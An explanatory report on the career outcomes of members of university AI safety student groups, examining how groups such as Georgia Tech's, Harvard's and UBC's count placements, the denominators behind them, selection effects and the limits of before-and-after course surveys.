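# Career outcomes of members of student AI safety groups

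## What student AI safety groups do and which careers they aim at

A student AI safety group is a student-run university organisation that teaches its members about risks from advanced artificial intelligence and helps them work on reducing those risks. The risks include people using AI to do serious harm and AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended. Some of the teaching is technical and covers how to make AI systems reliable and how to find out what goes on inside them. The rest covers policy, meaning the rules that governments and companies set for building and using AI.

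These groups hope to change their members' careers, and some say so openly. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, offers to connect members with mentors and with careers in AI policy and technical alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend). Members' later jobs are therefore a fair test of whether a group achieves its purpose, though a hard one to apply.

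### Harvard's group and the growth since 2022

Alexander Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, started the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022 to encourage other undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. The team followed a semester of dinners, reading groups and book giveaways about threats to humanity's survival. The founders then wrote individually to students they knew were interested, and admitted people considering a career in alignment. The team met for two hours on Monday evenings, with dinner. Members read research papers in silence for about half of that time, so nobody had to prepare, and then discussed them.

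After three months, the Harvard AI Safety Team had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety. The founders had used roughly that criterion for admission, so the high share is due more to whom they recruited than to any change in the members. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 the group had 35 members from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that roughly 50 other students were taking its course. The group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), says it has around 95 members across the undergraduate college and the graduate schools, including law, business and government.

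Most of the support for such groups now comes from Kairos' *Head of Groups* advert's author, Kairos, a nonprofit that started in mid-2024.

In July 2025 Kairos took over from the foundation Open Philanthropy in funding organisers, the students who run the groups. Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship pays for expenses such as meals and room bookings, starting with $500 per group, and pairs each organiser with an experienced mentor. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the purpose as preparing organisers and group members for careers in AI safety.

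In the autumn 2025 round, Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. By September 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 in the programme's early days. In its September 2026 job advert, Kairos put the worldwide network at nearly 100 groups and the money available to them at $9.5 million over two years. It had already used the phrase "nearly 100" in an autumn 2025 advert, so the figure doesn't show how much the network grew over the past year. There is still plenty of room for more groups. In summer 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which uses Kairos's money to recruit founders for new groups, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

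### What the groups offer

Most members join through an introductory course of weekly discussions that lasts six to eight weeks. Groups usually call it a "fellowship", a word that paid programmes outside universities also use. At MIT, about ten students meet two facilitators over dinner each week, with no work between meetings. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists a syllabus that covers, in order, the pace of AI development, evidence that AI systems misbehave, technical remedies, policy and careers in AI safety. At Harvard, AISST runs separate technical and policy courses and asks applicants to the technical one for some knowledge of machine learning. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* reports over a hundred applicants a semester, of whom the group has accepted around half.

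Georgia Tech's course lasts six weeks and enrolls more than 70 students each semester, according to Georgia Tech (2026). The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative found that in the 2025–26 academic year, its technical classes kept about half of their students to the end, while its policy classes kept 85%.

Alongside the course, groups run reading groups and practical training. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) describes a weekend machine-learning programme at Harvard that prepares members with a weaker technical background for research. MIT's group helps to run a bootcamp outside term time that takes students from Python and basic linear algebra to reproducing published machine-learning papers.

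Members also do research. Early projects at Harvard included methods for detecting anomalous AI behaviour and for locating the parts of a system responsible for a particular behaviour. Georgia Tech's members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years and have also responded to the US government's requests for information on policy.

The Harvard and MIT groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester. According to CAIAC, the group at Columbia University, students at the April 2025 retreat heard from staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Retreats like this let students meet possible employers long before they apply for a job.

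One-to-one talks take less planning. Georgia Tech's leaders hold about four a week with newcomers and consider them organisers' most neglected tool. They argue that a student rarely gives up a prestigious default career after some reading and a few lectures. A conversation lets an organiser find out what the student believes about AI and what stands in the way of a career change.

### From the course to a job

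The usual path starts with the introductory course and leads to active membership, a first research project, a training programme and then a job. The founders of Harvard's group saw it as a funnel for producing more safety researchers.

An engaged member is someone who stays active after the course. At Harvard and MIT, members must apply again to do this. Both groups generally expect applicants to have finished the course, though MIT's also accepts equivalent experience. Engaged members get 24-hour access to an office, weekly research discussions and small meetings with professionals. MIT's group also admits independent researchers and students from other Boston-area universities, so not all of its alumni studied at MIT.

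Many people stop at the first research project. Georgia Tech's organisers report that people who finish the course are generally not yet good enough for the most competitive training programmes, and that few professors work on AI safety and could supervise them. The organisers mentored six projects themselves and expect only two to produce something publishable. They also encouraged people to pick a mentor from an outside programme's list and try a short piece of research, but nobody continued independently afterwards. About 40 people joined the group's self-study classes in technical skills, and two of them still work with the group.

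Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time, remote programme meant for people at this stage. Participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on a project with an experienced researcher. SPAR requires no previous research experience, but it has become hard to get into. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a round in 2026 and expected to accept well over 500 people, which would mean turning down roughly nine in ten.

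MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a more intensive step. Participants spend 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, doing research under mentors from AI companies and research organisations. They receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, and MATS also pays for their housing, meals and travel. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants and advises people to gain research experience first, for instance through SPAR. ERA offers a funded research fellowship in Cambridge, England, with mentored projects on AI safety and governance. Astra, in Berkeley, also offers a period of mentored work.

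Through the Horizon Fellowship, the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service helps people with technical expertise move into government roles that deal with new technologies.

Not everyone takes the steps in order. Glenn Matlin was already a PhD student with research projects when the Georgia Tech course helped him prepare his application to MATS. Others move quickly; the AI Safety Seeding Initiative claims that top students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in 6 to 12 months. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants begin to make a difference after 5 to 9 months, but this group is perhaps only the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder.

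### The jobs at the end of the path

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Some study how neural networks work internally, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others design training methods to keep systems behaving as people intended. They work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies.

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies employ safety researchers, but also many people who do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Readers therefore cannot tell from an employer's name alone whether a former member works on safety. The founders of Harvard's group acknowledged at the outset that it might introduce AI to students who would later help build harmful systems.

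People in policy jobs study possible rules, advise legislators, write for think tanks or work in the public bodies that test AI and set standards for it. GovAI, a research institute that runs its own training programmes, listed the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's destinations in 2025. Lawyers have separate fellowships in research and advocacy, which the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association lists for students in *Getting into AI law and policy*.

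A group at George Washington University prepares students for AI policy work through a programme in which each participant writes a policy memo, and through visits and talks by people in the field. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, its founder believed that several students had become substantially more likely to enter AI policy, but expected only a small number of participants to do so. The founder also worried that building a government career can take a decade or more, which may be too slow if AI advances as fast as many in these groups expect.

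The range of jobs is widening. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field now had a greater shortage of generalists, people who can run programmes and organisations, than of researchers. So some former members find work recruiting and training the next members.

### Counting careers and explaining them

The number of participants who have reached such roles is the easiest outcome to establish, because organisers know their most active members and can list them. Georgia Tech's group reports more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time roles since its previous update, and Kairos has identified around 80 people in full-time jobs after its programmes. Such totals depend on which moves into training programmes or jobs the group counts as successes, or "placements". A three-month fellowship and a permanent post may count equally.

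The share of participants who get placements is harder to calculate, because it depends on who counts as a participant. Georgia Tech's group admitted about 170 people to its courses in 2025–26, including some who weren't students, and many dropped out. The group has 50 to 100 active members. The success rate is much higher as a share of active members than as a share of everyone who started a course, and the people who left early are the hardest to trace.

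It is harder still to tell how many would not have reached these roles without the group, because nobody can observe what the same student would have done without it. Suppose a student, Ines, joins an introductory course in her second year, completes a SPAR project and starts work at a safety research organisation in 2029. The group's counterfactual effect on Ines is the difference between what happened to her and what would have happened without the group. If she would otherwise have gone into banking, the group changed her career. But the group would list her as a placement even if she would have found SPAR by herself and started the same job on the same day, in which case its effect on her career would be zero.

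Suppose Ines had been reading about AI risk since school. Students like her are more likely than their classmates to join an AI safety group, and more likely to enter the field whether or not they join one. Because of this selection effect, members would have different careers from non-members even if the groups had influenced nobody. Georgia Tech fits this pattern, since almost everyone there who completed a competitive programme, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, had shown an interest early on. In a comment under Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, one of its organisers estimated that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. The group may still have influenced students who were already interested, because they may have needed a mentor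 or an introduction.

Ines might also have reached the same organisation without the group, but only in 2031, after a master's degree. In that case the group brings her into the field two years earlier, and the field gains two years of her work rather than a whole career. The same Georgia Tech organiser thought that helping students to a first publication in AI safety could get them into full-time work much sooner. Two extra years of work may be worth a great deal to people who expect the decisive years of AI development to come soon.

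## What the groups themselves report

Student groups publish a lot about their courses but very little about what members do afterwards. The fullest account is a retrospective on the 2025–26 academic year, which the organisers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative published in July 2026. They count 15 or more members who moved into paid fellowships and full-time roles after the previous update, which covered 2024–25. They also give details that most groups don't publish, such as how many people applied to each course and which projects failed.

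### Where Georgia Tech's members went

The organisers list 13 destinations. Seven are programmes: MATS, Astra, ERA, SPAR, the Horizon Fellowship, the Pivotal Fellowship (a research programme in London) and an Anthropic fellowship for outside researchers. Five are organisations: METR, the Georgia House of Representatives, an alignment team at Meta, and two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the American Enterprise Institute. The remaining entry is grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

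The organisers say that members joined "many" SPAR projects but give no number for any destination, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 15 now have permanent jobs. The position at the Georgia House of Representatives, for instance, could be a staff job or a summer internship. One person can also account for two entries. The list includes both Astra and METR, and an organiser who completed Astra is now chief of staff at METR.

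In April 2026, a Georgia Tech news article about the group listed Anthropic, RAND, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the Horizon Institute for Public Service as places where alumni have gone. RAND and the UK institute are missing from the organisers' list for 2025–26, so the university was probably counting alumni from every year since the group started in 2022. The group's founder is now a PhD student at the graduate school run by RAND, a research organisation. If he is the alumnus at RAND, that entry refers to a doctorate, not a job. "Anthropic" could likewise mean a job or the fellowship.

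The organisers report their failures openly, which makes their successes easier to believe. The technical practice groups kept only two of about 40 people. A year earlier, the groups had eight members, and the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers after graduating. Some of those who left may be doing safety work elsewhere, but the organisers don't report what happened to them. The organisers concluded that such a demanding curriculum needs closer supervision, so they closed the practice groups and now run workshops of two or three hours instead.

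The organisers mentored six research projects. Only two are likely to be publishable, and even those took much longer than planned. Participants and organisers ran out of time. The organisers also think the scheme failed to select the best people, because it was easy to say yes at the start and slack off later. A fair success rate has to include these people, even though nobody would look for them in a list of placements.

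### Who applied and who stayed

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative ran a technical and a policy version of its introductory course in each term of 2025–26. The organisers report the number of applications and acceptances for each, and the totals and percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Course | Applications | From non-students | Accepted | Non-students accepted | Share accepted |
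|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | 29 | about 58 | 13 | 39% |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | 38 | about 22 | 9 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 3 | 68 | 2 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 78% |
| Whole year | 359 | 73 | about 169 | 27 | 47% |

Undergraduates took 70 of the 169 places, master's students 52 and PhD students 20. About 75 places were online. The acceptance rate more than doubled in the spring because far fewer people applied. The organisers say they had no room for several excellent applicants in the autumn.

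About 50% of participants in the group's technical classes and 85% in its policy classes finished, which comes to around 100 people if everyone the group accepted turned up at the start. In feedback, the organisers found that some participants were extremely engaged, while many others stopped attending or doing the reading.

In 2024–25 the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative received over 160 applications and ran 16 classes of six to eight students, for a total of 96 to 128 participants. The organisers estimated that under 20% of participants became engaged members, or about 25 people at most. They also estimated that over 90% of their engaged members and organisers had taken the course.

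The organisers count 50 to 100 active members for 2025–26. If fewer than a fifth of that year's course participants stayed on, as in the year before, the courses added at most 34 of these members. The rest must have joined in earlier years or without taking a course, unless the organisers now use "active" more loosely than they used "engaged".

### What share of participants succeeded

The same 15 placements look very different depending on the denominator, the number of people that they are a share of.

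| Denominator | Number of people or applications | 15 placements as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 359 | 4% |
| Acceptances | 169 | 9% |
| Acceptances, students only | 142 | 11% |
| Participants who finished (estimate) | about 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15% to 30% |

None of these figures is a true conversion rate, meaning the share of people who started the course and later reached a programme or job. Calculating that would require following the same people from start to finish. Georgia Tech's organisers counted the people who applied and the people who succeeded in the same year, and these are partly different people.

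The chief of staff at METR, for example, is one of the successes but was not among the 2025–26 applicants. He helped write the retrospective on 2024–25, so he was already an organiser before any of the 359 applications arrived. He had joined through a dinner with another organiser, who recruited him within about a week.

The opposite happens with newcomers. More than half of the acceptances, 89 of 169, came in the spring, so those people had only a few months to find a position before the retrospective appeared. Undergraduates may need much longer. The organisers estimated in their 2024–25 retrospective that a good first-year student takes at least two years to gain enough technical skill for a job in industry. Some of the people in the denominator will therefore succeed later, and future retrospectives will count their successes relative to other people's applications.

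The 359 applications may also have come from fewer than 359 people, because someone could apply to both courses, or apply again in the spring after the group turned them down in the autumn. If many people did so, the true share is somewhat higher than 4%. Including non-students also makes the share harder to interpret. They sent 40% of the applications to the autumn policy course, and some of them may already have had careers in policy or technology. They could move into an AI safety job without the help a student needs from the group, or take the course out of curiosity with no intention of moving.

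Admissions policy alone can change the placement rate. If the group had kept to its autumn acceptance rate of 33% all year, it would have accepted about 118 people. If these had still included everyone who was later placed, the same 15 placements would have been 13% of acceptances instead of 9%.

The organisers call 2025–26 an "outlier year", so there's no reason to expect 15 placements every year. They give no count for 2024–25, so it's unclear how unusual 2025–26 was. Small counts also vary by chance. A group that averaged 15 placements a year would quite often report 11 or 19 without getting better or worse.

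An established group at a large technical university can have more than a dozen members enter selective programmes and jobs within about a year, though most people who take its course do not do so in that time.

### What other groups publish

The home page of Harvard's group, AISST, shows one set of logos for organisations that members "have worked with" and another for those where members have gone on to full-time employment. Many groups don't make this useful distinction. But the page has no dates and doesn't show how many members each logo represents.

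AISST (2024) counted over 24 technical papers and policy works that members had released since the start of June that year. Undergraduates led some of them, and one undergraduate was the sole author of a proposal for licensing large AI projects. However, two experienced researchers, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard and a safety researcher at Anthropic, contributed to nine of the works. The Anthropic researcher had organised the group's introductory course in 2022, so it would be odd to count his papers as a result of taking it. Three of the papers are about MRI scans. The total is a fair measure of how much research members were doing, but it is weak evidence of how many people the group had brought into AI safety.

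Older figures from Harvard and MIT are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), over 230 people applied to the two groups' joint introductory course that autumn. About 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending towards the end of term. In the separate policy classes, 14 of the 15 participants stayed. Georgia Tech's technical courses also lose more participants than its policy courses, so high dropout from technical courses is probably not limited to one university.

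The Harvard and MIT organisers also ran two retreats for 85 people that term, and several participants at each said they were now significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI alignment or a related field. Those answers may reflect the excitement of the weekend. Four years have since passed, which is long enough for a follow-up to check whether these participants pursued such careers.

MIT AI Alignment now reports more than 300 active members, over 1,300 people on its Slack and 43 papers by members and alumni. It reports at least three times as many active members as Georgia Tech's group, but the two groups may define "active" differently, and MIT's total may include many people from outside the university.

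MIT AI Alignment says its members and alumni have gone on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that does technical safety research), the AI Futures Project (which publishes forecasts about AI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It doesn't give numbers or job titles, so some of the jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic may be in capabilities work. The group doesn't require its introductory course, so a researcher who already has publications could join, take a job at METR a year later and become one of the group's alumni there.

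The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) became an independent organisation in summer 2024. According to its *About Us*, it aims to support people in Oxford who already work on AI safety and to introduce new students to the field. A count of careers would have to separate these two groups, because people in the first were already in the field. OAISI publishes biographies of its committee instead of totals, and several members had experience elsewhere. The president for 2025–26 became concerned about AI risk in 2022 while at Cambridge. In *Current members*, an earlier committee list, a first-year undergraduate mentions previous contract work for METR. If OAISI put METR's logo on a list of destinations, it might be taking credit for work done before the group had much chance to help.

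Other groups report less about their members' careers. Anderson, a former director of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, reports more than 130 members, over 80 of them in advanced reading groups, but these figures measure activity rather than careers. Cornell AI Alignment displays the logos of organisations its members have worked with, including Google DeepMind, METR, MATS and Kairos. Kairos funds student groups, so its logo could refer to a grant or training rather than a job.

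Funders' public records don't supply the missing career data. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists grants to a nonprofit that supports the Harvard and MIT groups. One grant of $1,170,000 was for the two groups' operating costs, and another of $387,741 was for outreach and education that included support for them. The entries give each grant's amount and purpose but not how many members went on to careers in the field.

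Of these six groups, only Georgia Tech's gives a number for its members' placements. Groups with good news have more reason to publish it than groups without, such as the one at the University of British Columbia, whose organisers admit in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they lack Harvard's success stories. Multiplying Georgia Tech's figure of 15 by the number of groups worldwide would therefore almost certainly give far too high a total.

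### What counts as a placement

A group can count a SPAR project, MATS and a permanent job as one placement each, although they differ widely in length. A SPAR project takes between 65 and 260 hours, MATS takes nearly 500 hours assuming a normal working week, and a permanent job takes around 2,000 hours in the first year alone.

In a hypothetical group, ten members complete a SPAR project, four of them go on to MATS, and one of those four then gets a permanent research job. The group could accurately report 15 placements by counting every step, 10 by counting each person once, 4 by also leaving out part-time projects, or 1 by counting only permanent jobs.

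Georgia Tech's organisers count members, so someone who did two programmes should appear only once in their total. Their phrase "paid fellowships & full-time roles" seems to exclude part-time research, but they list SPAR among the places where members found opportunities, and elsewhere in the retrospective they describe the 15 more broadly as people in "AI safety roles". The number of permanent jobs could be anywhere from one (the chief of staff at METR) to most of the 15.

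Kairos (2026) used a much stricter test to count the roughly 80 people in full-time jobs after its programmes. It included only people working full-time at an organisation it considered committed to AI safety, and its staff checked every case by hand. By that standard, current MATS participants and people with SPAR projects would not count. The jobs at the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute might not count either, depending on how Kairos judged the employer.

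Kairos calls its estimate conservative. It reported in an autumn 2025 advert that it had already trained over 600 people, so 80 is at most about 13% of its participants. This is close to some of the Georgia Tech percentages, but the two aren't comparable because most people Kairos trains are in SPAR, which is far more selective and doesn't require them to have belonged to a student group.

Temporary posts in field-building, the work of recruiting and supporting people who may enter AI safety, make placements even harder to define. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first round of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley that Kairos runs with the research centre Constellation. One resident spent part of the summer organising MIT's student group, and another, the co-president of Stanford's group, was working on its logistics and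 strategy. A loose definition would count both residencies as placements, although part of the residents' work was running the same groups that would report them.

The table below sets the groups' published figures side by side, with Kairos's count for comparison.

| Source | What it reports | Period | Possible denominator | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative | More than 15 members | Since the 2024–25 update | 359 applications, 169 acceptances or 50–100 active members | A paid fellowship or full-time role |
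| Georgia Tech | Five named organisations | Probably 2022 to April 2026 | None | Alumni "placed" there |
| AISST (Harvard) | Logos of employers | Undated | About 95 current members | Full-time employment |
| AISST (Harvard) | Over 24 papers and policy works | Summer 2024 | None | A publication by a member |
| MIT AI Alignment | Six named employers | Undated | Over 300 active members | Having gone on to work there |
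| MIT AI Alignment | 43 papers | Undated | None, as alumni are included | A paper by a member or former member |
| OAISI (Oxford) | Committee biographies | 2025–26 | None | None given |
| Anderson (Wisconsin) | Over 130 members | Undated | None | None given |
| Cornell AI Alignment | Logos of organisations | Undated | None | Having "worked with" them |
| Kairos | About 80 people | Mid-2024 to 2026 | Over 600 participants by autumn 2025 | A full-time job at an organisation committed to AI safety |

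Current membership figures for the Harvard and MIT groups are a poor base for calculating the share of members with these outcomes, because most of the alumni have left and the groups were smaller when they joined.

### Members who were interested already

Georgia Tech's organisers noticed early interest in nearly all the members who had succeeded or seemed likely to stay in the field. These members may have been interested before they joined, in which case the group mainly found people who were already heading towards the field, or the course may have created their interest in the first few weeks.

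The share of successful participants who showed early interest needs to be compared with the share among all participants. Most people who apply to an AI safety course are presumably interested in AI safety. If nine in ten of all participants showed early interest, the same share among those who succeeded would be unsurprising. The organisers don't say how many participants with early interest didn't succeed. They also rely partly on their own forecast of who will stay in the field, which a student's early enthusiasm probably influences.

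The organisers also give the most help to the members who look most promising, which makes it hard to tell how much the help matters. They advise other groups to do the same by recommending such members for research projects, sending them to workshops and telling them they would make good organisers. During 2025–26 they took promising members and organisers to Washington to learn about policy, and to a research conference in Berkeley. A keen student who then gets into MATS may have succeeded because of their keenness, the help or both. A lottery for the 80 or so autumn places, which drew 244 applications, could have begun to separate the two effects.

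Evidence from other groups also suggests that many members arrive with an interest in AI safety or even a career under way. AISST wrote in 2024 that many of its members "come to AISST equipped to contribute" and that others learn through its courses. But one person who commented on Georgia Tech's retrospective credited the group with a substantial part in introducing them to AI safety, which they later chose to work on full-time.

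Some organisers don't claim to do much more than speed up members' careers. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of Oxford's group describes the plan as attracting people with talks and social events, letting those who are interested opt into reading groups and research projects, and then accelerating their careers. This plan doesn't require the group to persuade uninterested people.

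In a comment on the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's 2024–25 retrospective, an organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that giving very inexperienced students their first research project could make them ready for an AI safety organisation about a year sooner, though the whole process would probably still take three years or more. On that estimate, a beginner who joined Georgia Tech's course in autumn 2025 would probably not reach such an organisation before late 2028.

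## Surveys before and after an introductory course

A group can ask participants about their career plans at the start and end of a course, which lets it look for an effect without waiting years for its members to find jobs. The University of British Columbia (UBC) group in Vancouver did this in its first year, 2024–25, and its founders published the results in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*.

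### What UBC's participants intended

The founders, Lucy and Josh, received 58 applications for their technical introductory course in the first term and accepted 32 people. Participants met for two hours a week in groups of six to eight. After the first session and again after the seventh and final session, they anonymously rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

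The average rose from 3.41 among the 22 people who answered the first survey to 3.69 among the 16 who answered the last. The median was 3.5 both times. If everyone chose a whole number, the share of respondents who intended to have such a career (those who chose 4 or 5) was exactly half both times, 11 of 22 at the start and 8 of 16 at the end.

Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one. He also led one of the discussion groups and didn't get the impression that people were changing their plans. This surprised him. He had started the group partly because he believed students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk might redirect many of them.

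The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, out of roughly 50 who took part in the group's programmes that year. They guess that the group helped lead at least some of them into the field. Before the year began, they hoped that at least four people would be working on AI safety within two years because of the group. They have met that goal if the group made the difference for at least four of the seven.

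Lucy met one student by chance at a dance class, and he already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. If he is one of the seven, the group may have changed little for him. The founders' own careers probably changed more, but a survey of course participants would not measure that. Lucy spent the second term on the Pivotal Fellowship in London, and both founders were leaving the group for direct work in AI safety, a field they say they entered through organising.

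### Why so few acted

Josh offers several explanations for the small shift. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, and UBC has no interested professors and no significant AI safety organisation nearby. Some students need a secure income or have to meet their families' expectations. Others don't think AI safety is important enough to justify months of unpaid study while they apply for jobs. Josh thinks people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk, and the course lasted only seven sessions.

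The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. The group had advertised itself as a place to discuss every kind of AI risk, including bias and deepfakes, and most of its members cared mainly about harms that AI already causes. A student who finished the course determined to work on biased algorithms would have had good reason to disagree with a statement about global catastrophic risks.

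Even the students who said they intended such a career did little to pursue it during the course. The organisers offered an optional project over the reading break. A few participants expressed interest, but nobody did one. Only two people came to a later one-day project event. Josh blames the lack of mentors and the timing, which was the week before final exams. He thinks projects should have been compulsory and announced at the start of the course.

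Lack of commitment can't be the whole explanation, because the group's technical training in the second term went better, and few participants dropped out. It used the curriculum of ARENA, a programme that teaches the programming skills needed for safety research. The group accepted 15 of 26 applicants, and those 15 met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks. They got through only half of the first chapter, but they were willing to give up their evenings when someone booked a room, bought dinner and set the exercises.

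### What the difference between the averages can show

The two UBC averages come from different sets of people. At least six people who answered the first survey didn't answer the last, and the organisers can't match anyone's first answer to their last. If the less committed people leave, the average rises even if nobody changes their mind. The invented answers below produce exactly the averages and medians that UBC reported.

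| Answer | After session 1 | Left before the end | After session 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Number of people | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Average | 3.41 | 2.67 | 3.69 |

Here all 16 people who stayed gave the same answer in both surveys. The average rose only because the six who left had a lower average than the rest.

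Dropout can also hide an effect. If the six missing people had all answered 4 in the first survey, the other 16 would have started at an average of 3.19 and risen by half a point. If the six had all answered 2, the others would have started at 3.94 and fallen by a quarter of a point. UBC's figures are consistent with all of these possibilities.

Chance also matters in such a small survey. If answers were typically about one point from the average, a difference of up to about 0.6 points in either direction would not be unusual even if the course had no effect.

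A small average shift can also come from a large effect on one or two people. If two of the 16 had moved from 3 to 5, they would have raised the average by 0.25, nearly the whole observed difference. If both then spent their careers in AI safety, the course would have been well worth running, even if it changed nothing for the other 14. But two people who moved from 1 to 3 would have raised the average by just as much, and neither would be likely to enter the field.

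Organisers could fix some of this with little effort. Participants could put a private code on both forms, so that organisers could pair the answers without knowing anyone's name. Organisers could also send the second form to people who had left the course. Pairing wouldn't show what participants would have intended without the course, since two months of news about AI might change a student's plans anyway. UBC didn't accept 26 of its applicants that term, and asking them the same question twice would have given the founders a rough comparison. Josh forgot to run the survey in the second term, so there is only one set of results.

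### Other surveys of short courses

Few student groups have published surveys like UBC's, but a larger course shows how much dropout can matter. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a ten-week online programme, mostly for undergraduates, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, which they had to complete to receive the last part of their stipend. Forty-four said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite.

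Seventy percent of graduates came to see AI safety as more important, but the survey didn't include another 41 students who had dropped out. If none of those 41 did, the share falls to 42% of all students. Twelve of the dropouts said they wanted to spend their time on other things, which suggests weaker interest. Thirteen gave personal, family or health reasons, which could affect even very interested students. Woodside acknowledges that the sample is biased towards graduates and planned to survey students again the following spring.

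The programme's survey asked students at the end how their views had changed, so there was no need to match two sets of answers. But people who have just finished a demanding course may overestimate its effect on them. Many graduates were also interested beforehand, and two-thirds had already read a book on AI safety. Some became less keen to do safety research. Woodside doesn't regard this as necessarily bad, because many students had joined to find out whether the work suited them. In a survey like UBC's, the answers of students who became less keen would lower the average.

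Other surveys have no earlier answers to compare with. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes 61 responses from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course. The vast majority of respondents said their next step would be to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many may have planned this before they enrolled.

### From intention to job

Even if a course reliably strengthened students' intentions, fewer of them would change careers than said they would. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, reviews of psychological research have found that intentions explain 18% to 23% of the variation in behaviour. In experiments, medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites analyses in which roughly half of people who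 intended to adopt a healthy behaviour, such as attending a cancer screening, didn't do so.

Building a career takes years and depends on employers, whereas going to a screening takes an afternoon and depends mostly on the person who intends to go. Medical students are a closer comparison because researchers have followed them for long periods. *Dynamics of career intentions in a medical student cohort* tracked 262 students over four years, and only 18% named the same specialty every year. Their plans became more stable towards the end of their studies, so a first-year student's answer is probably less reliable than a final-year student's.

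Studies of medical students disagree on whether intending to work in a rural area predicts doing so. *Are Medical Graduates' Job Choices for Rural Practice Consistent with their Initial Intentions?* reports that students who had this intention when they started medical school had 1.86 times the odds of working in a rural area three years after graduating. Another study found no significant link after adjusting for other differences between students. In that study, the deciding factor was whether students had trained at a rural clinical school. If AI safety works the same way, a research project may do more for a student's career than a discussion course that only strengthens their intentions.

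*The Impact of Rural Clinical Placements on Medical Students' Career Choices*, a 2026 review, treats intention as a key predictor of where doctors later work. It cites an Australian programme in which 9% of students intended to become rural family doctors after one placement, 19% after four, and 65% among those who completed the whole programme. The review presents this as a clear effect of more exposure. But students who already wanted to work in the countryside were presumably more likely to finish, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed in the programme, as in the invented UBC example.

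People who intend to work in AI safety are probably less likely to do so than medical students who intend to work in rural areas, because rural areas are often short of doctors, whereas MATS rejects more than nine in ten applicants.

### Whether organisers can predict who will stay

Organisers can also track what participants do after a course rather than what they say they intend to do. Woodside had earlier tried this with Jessica McCurdy at Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They thought survey answers about a course's effect on someone's career were too ambiguous, so they measured how involved each participant later became in the group.

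In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside compared this involvement with participants' scores from their admission interviews. Interviewers rated applicants from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the group generally admitted about the top 15. The organisers later ranked each cohort by engagement, from people who dropped out to those who became the group's president. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they were identical and 0 means they were unrelated.

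| Cohort | People interviewed | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

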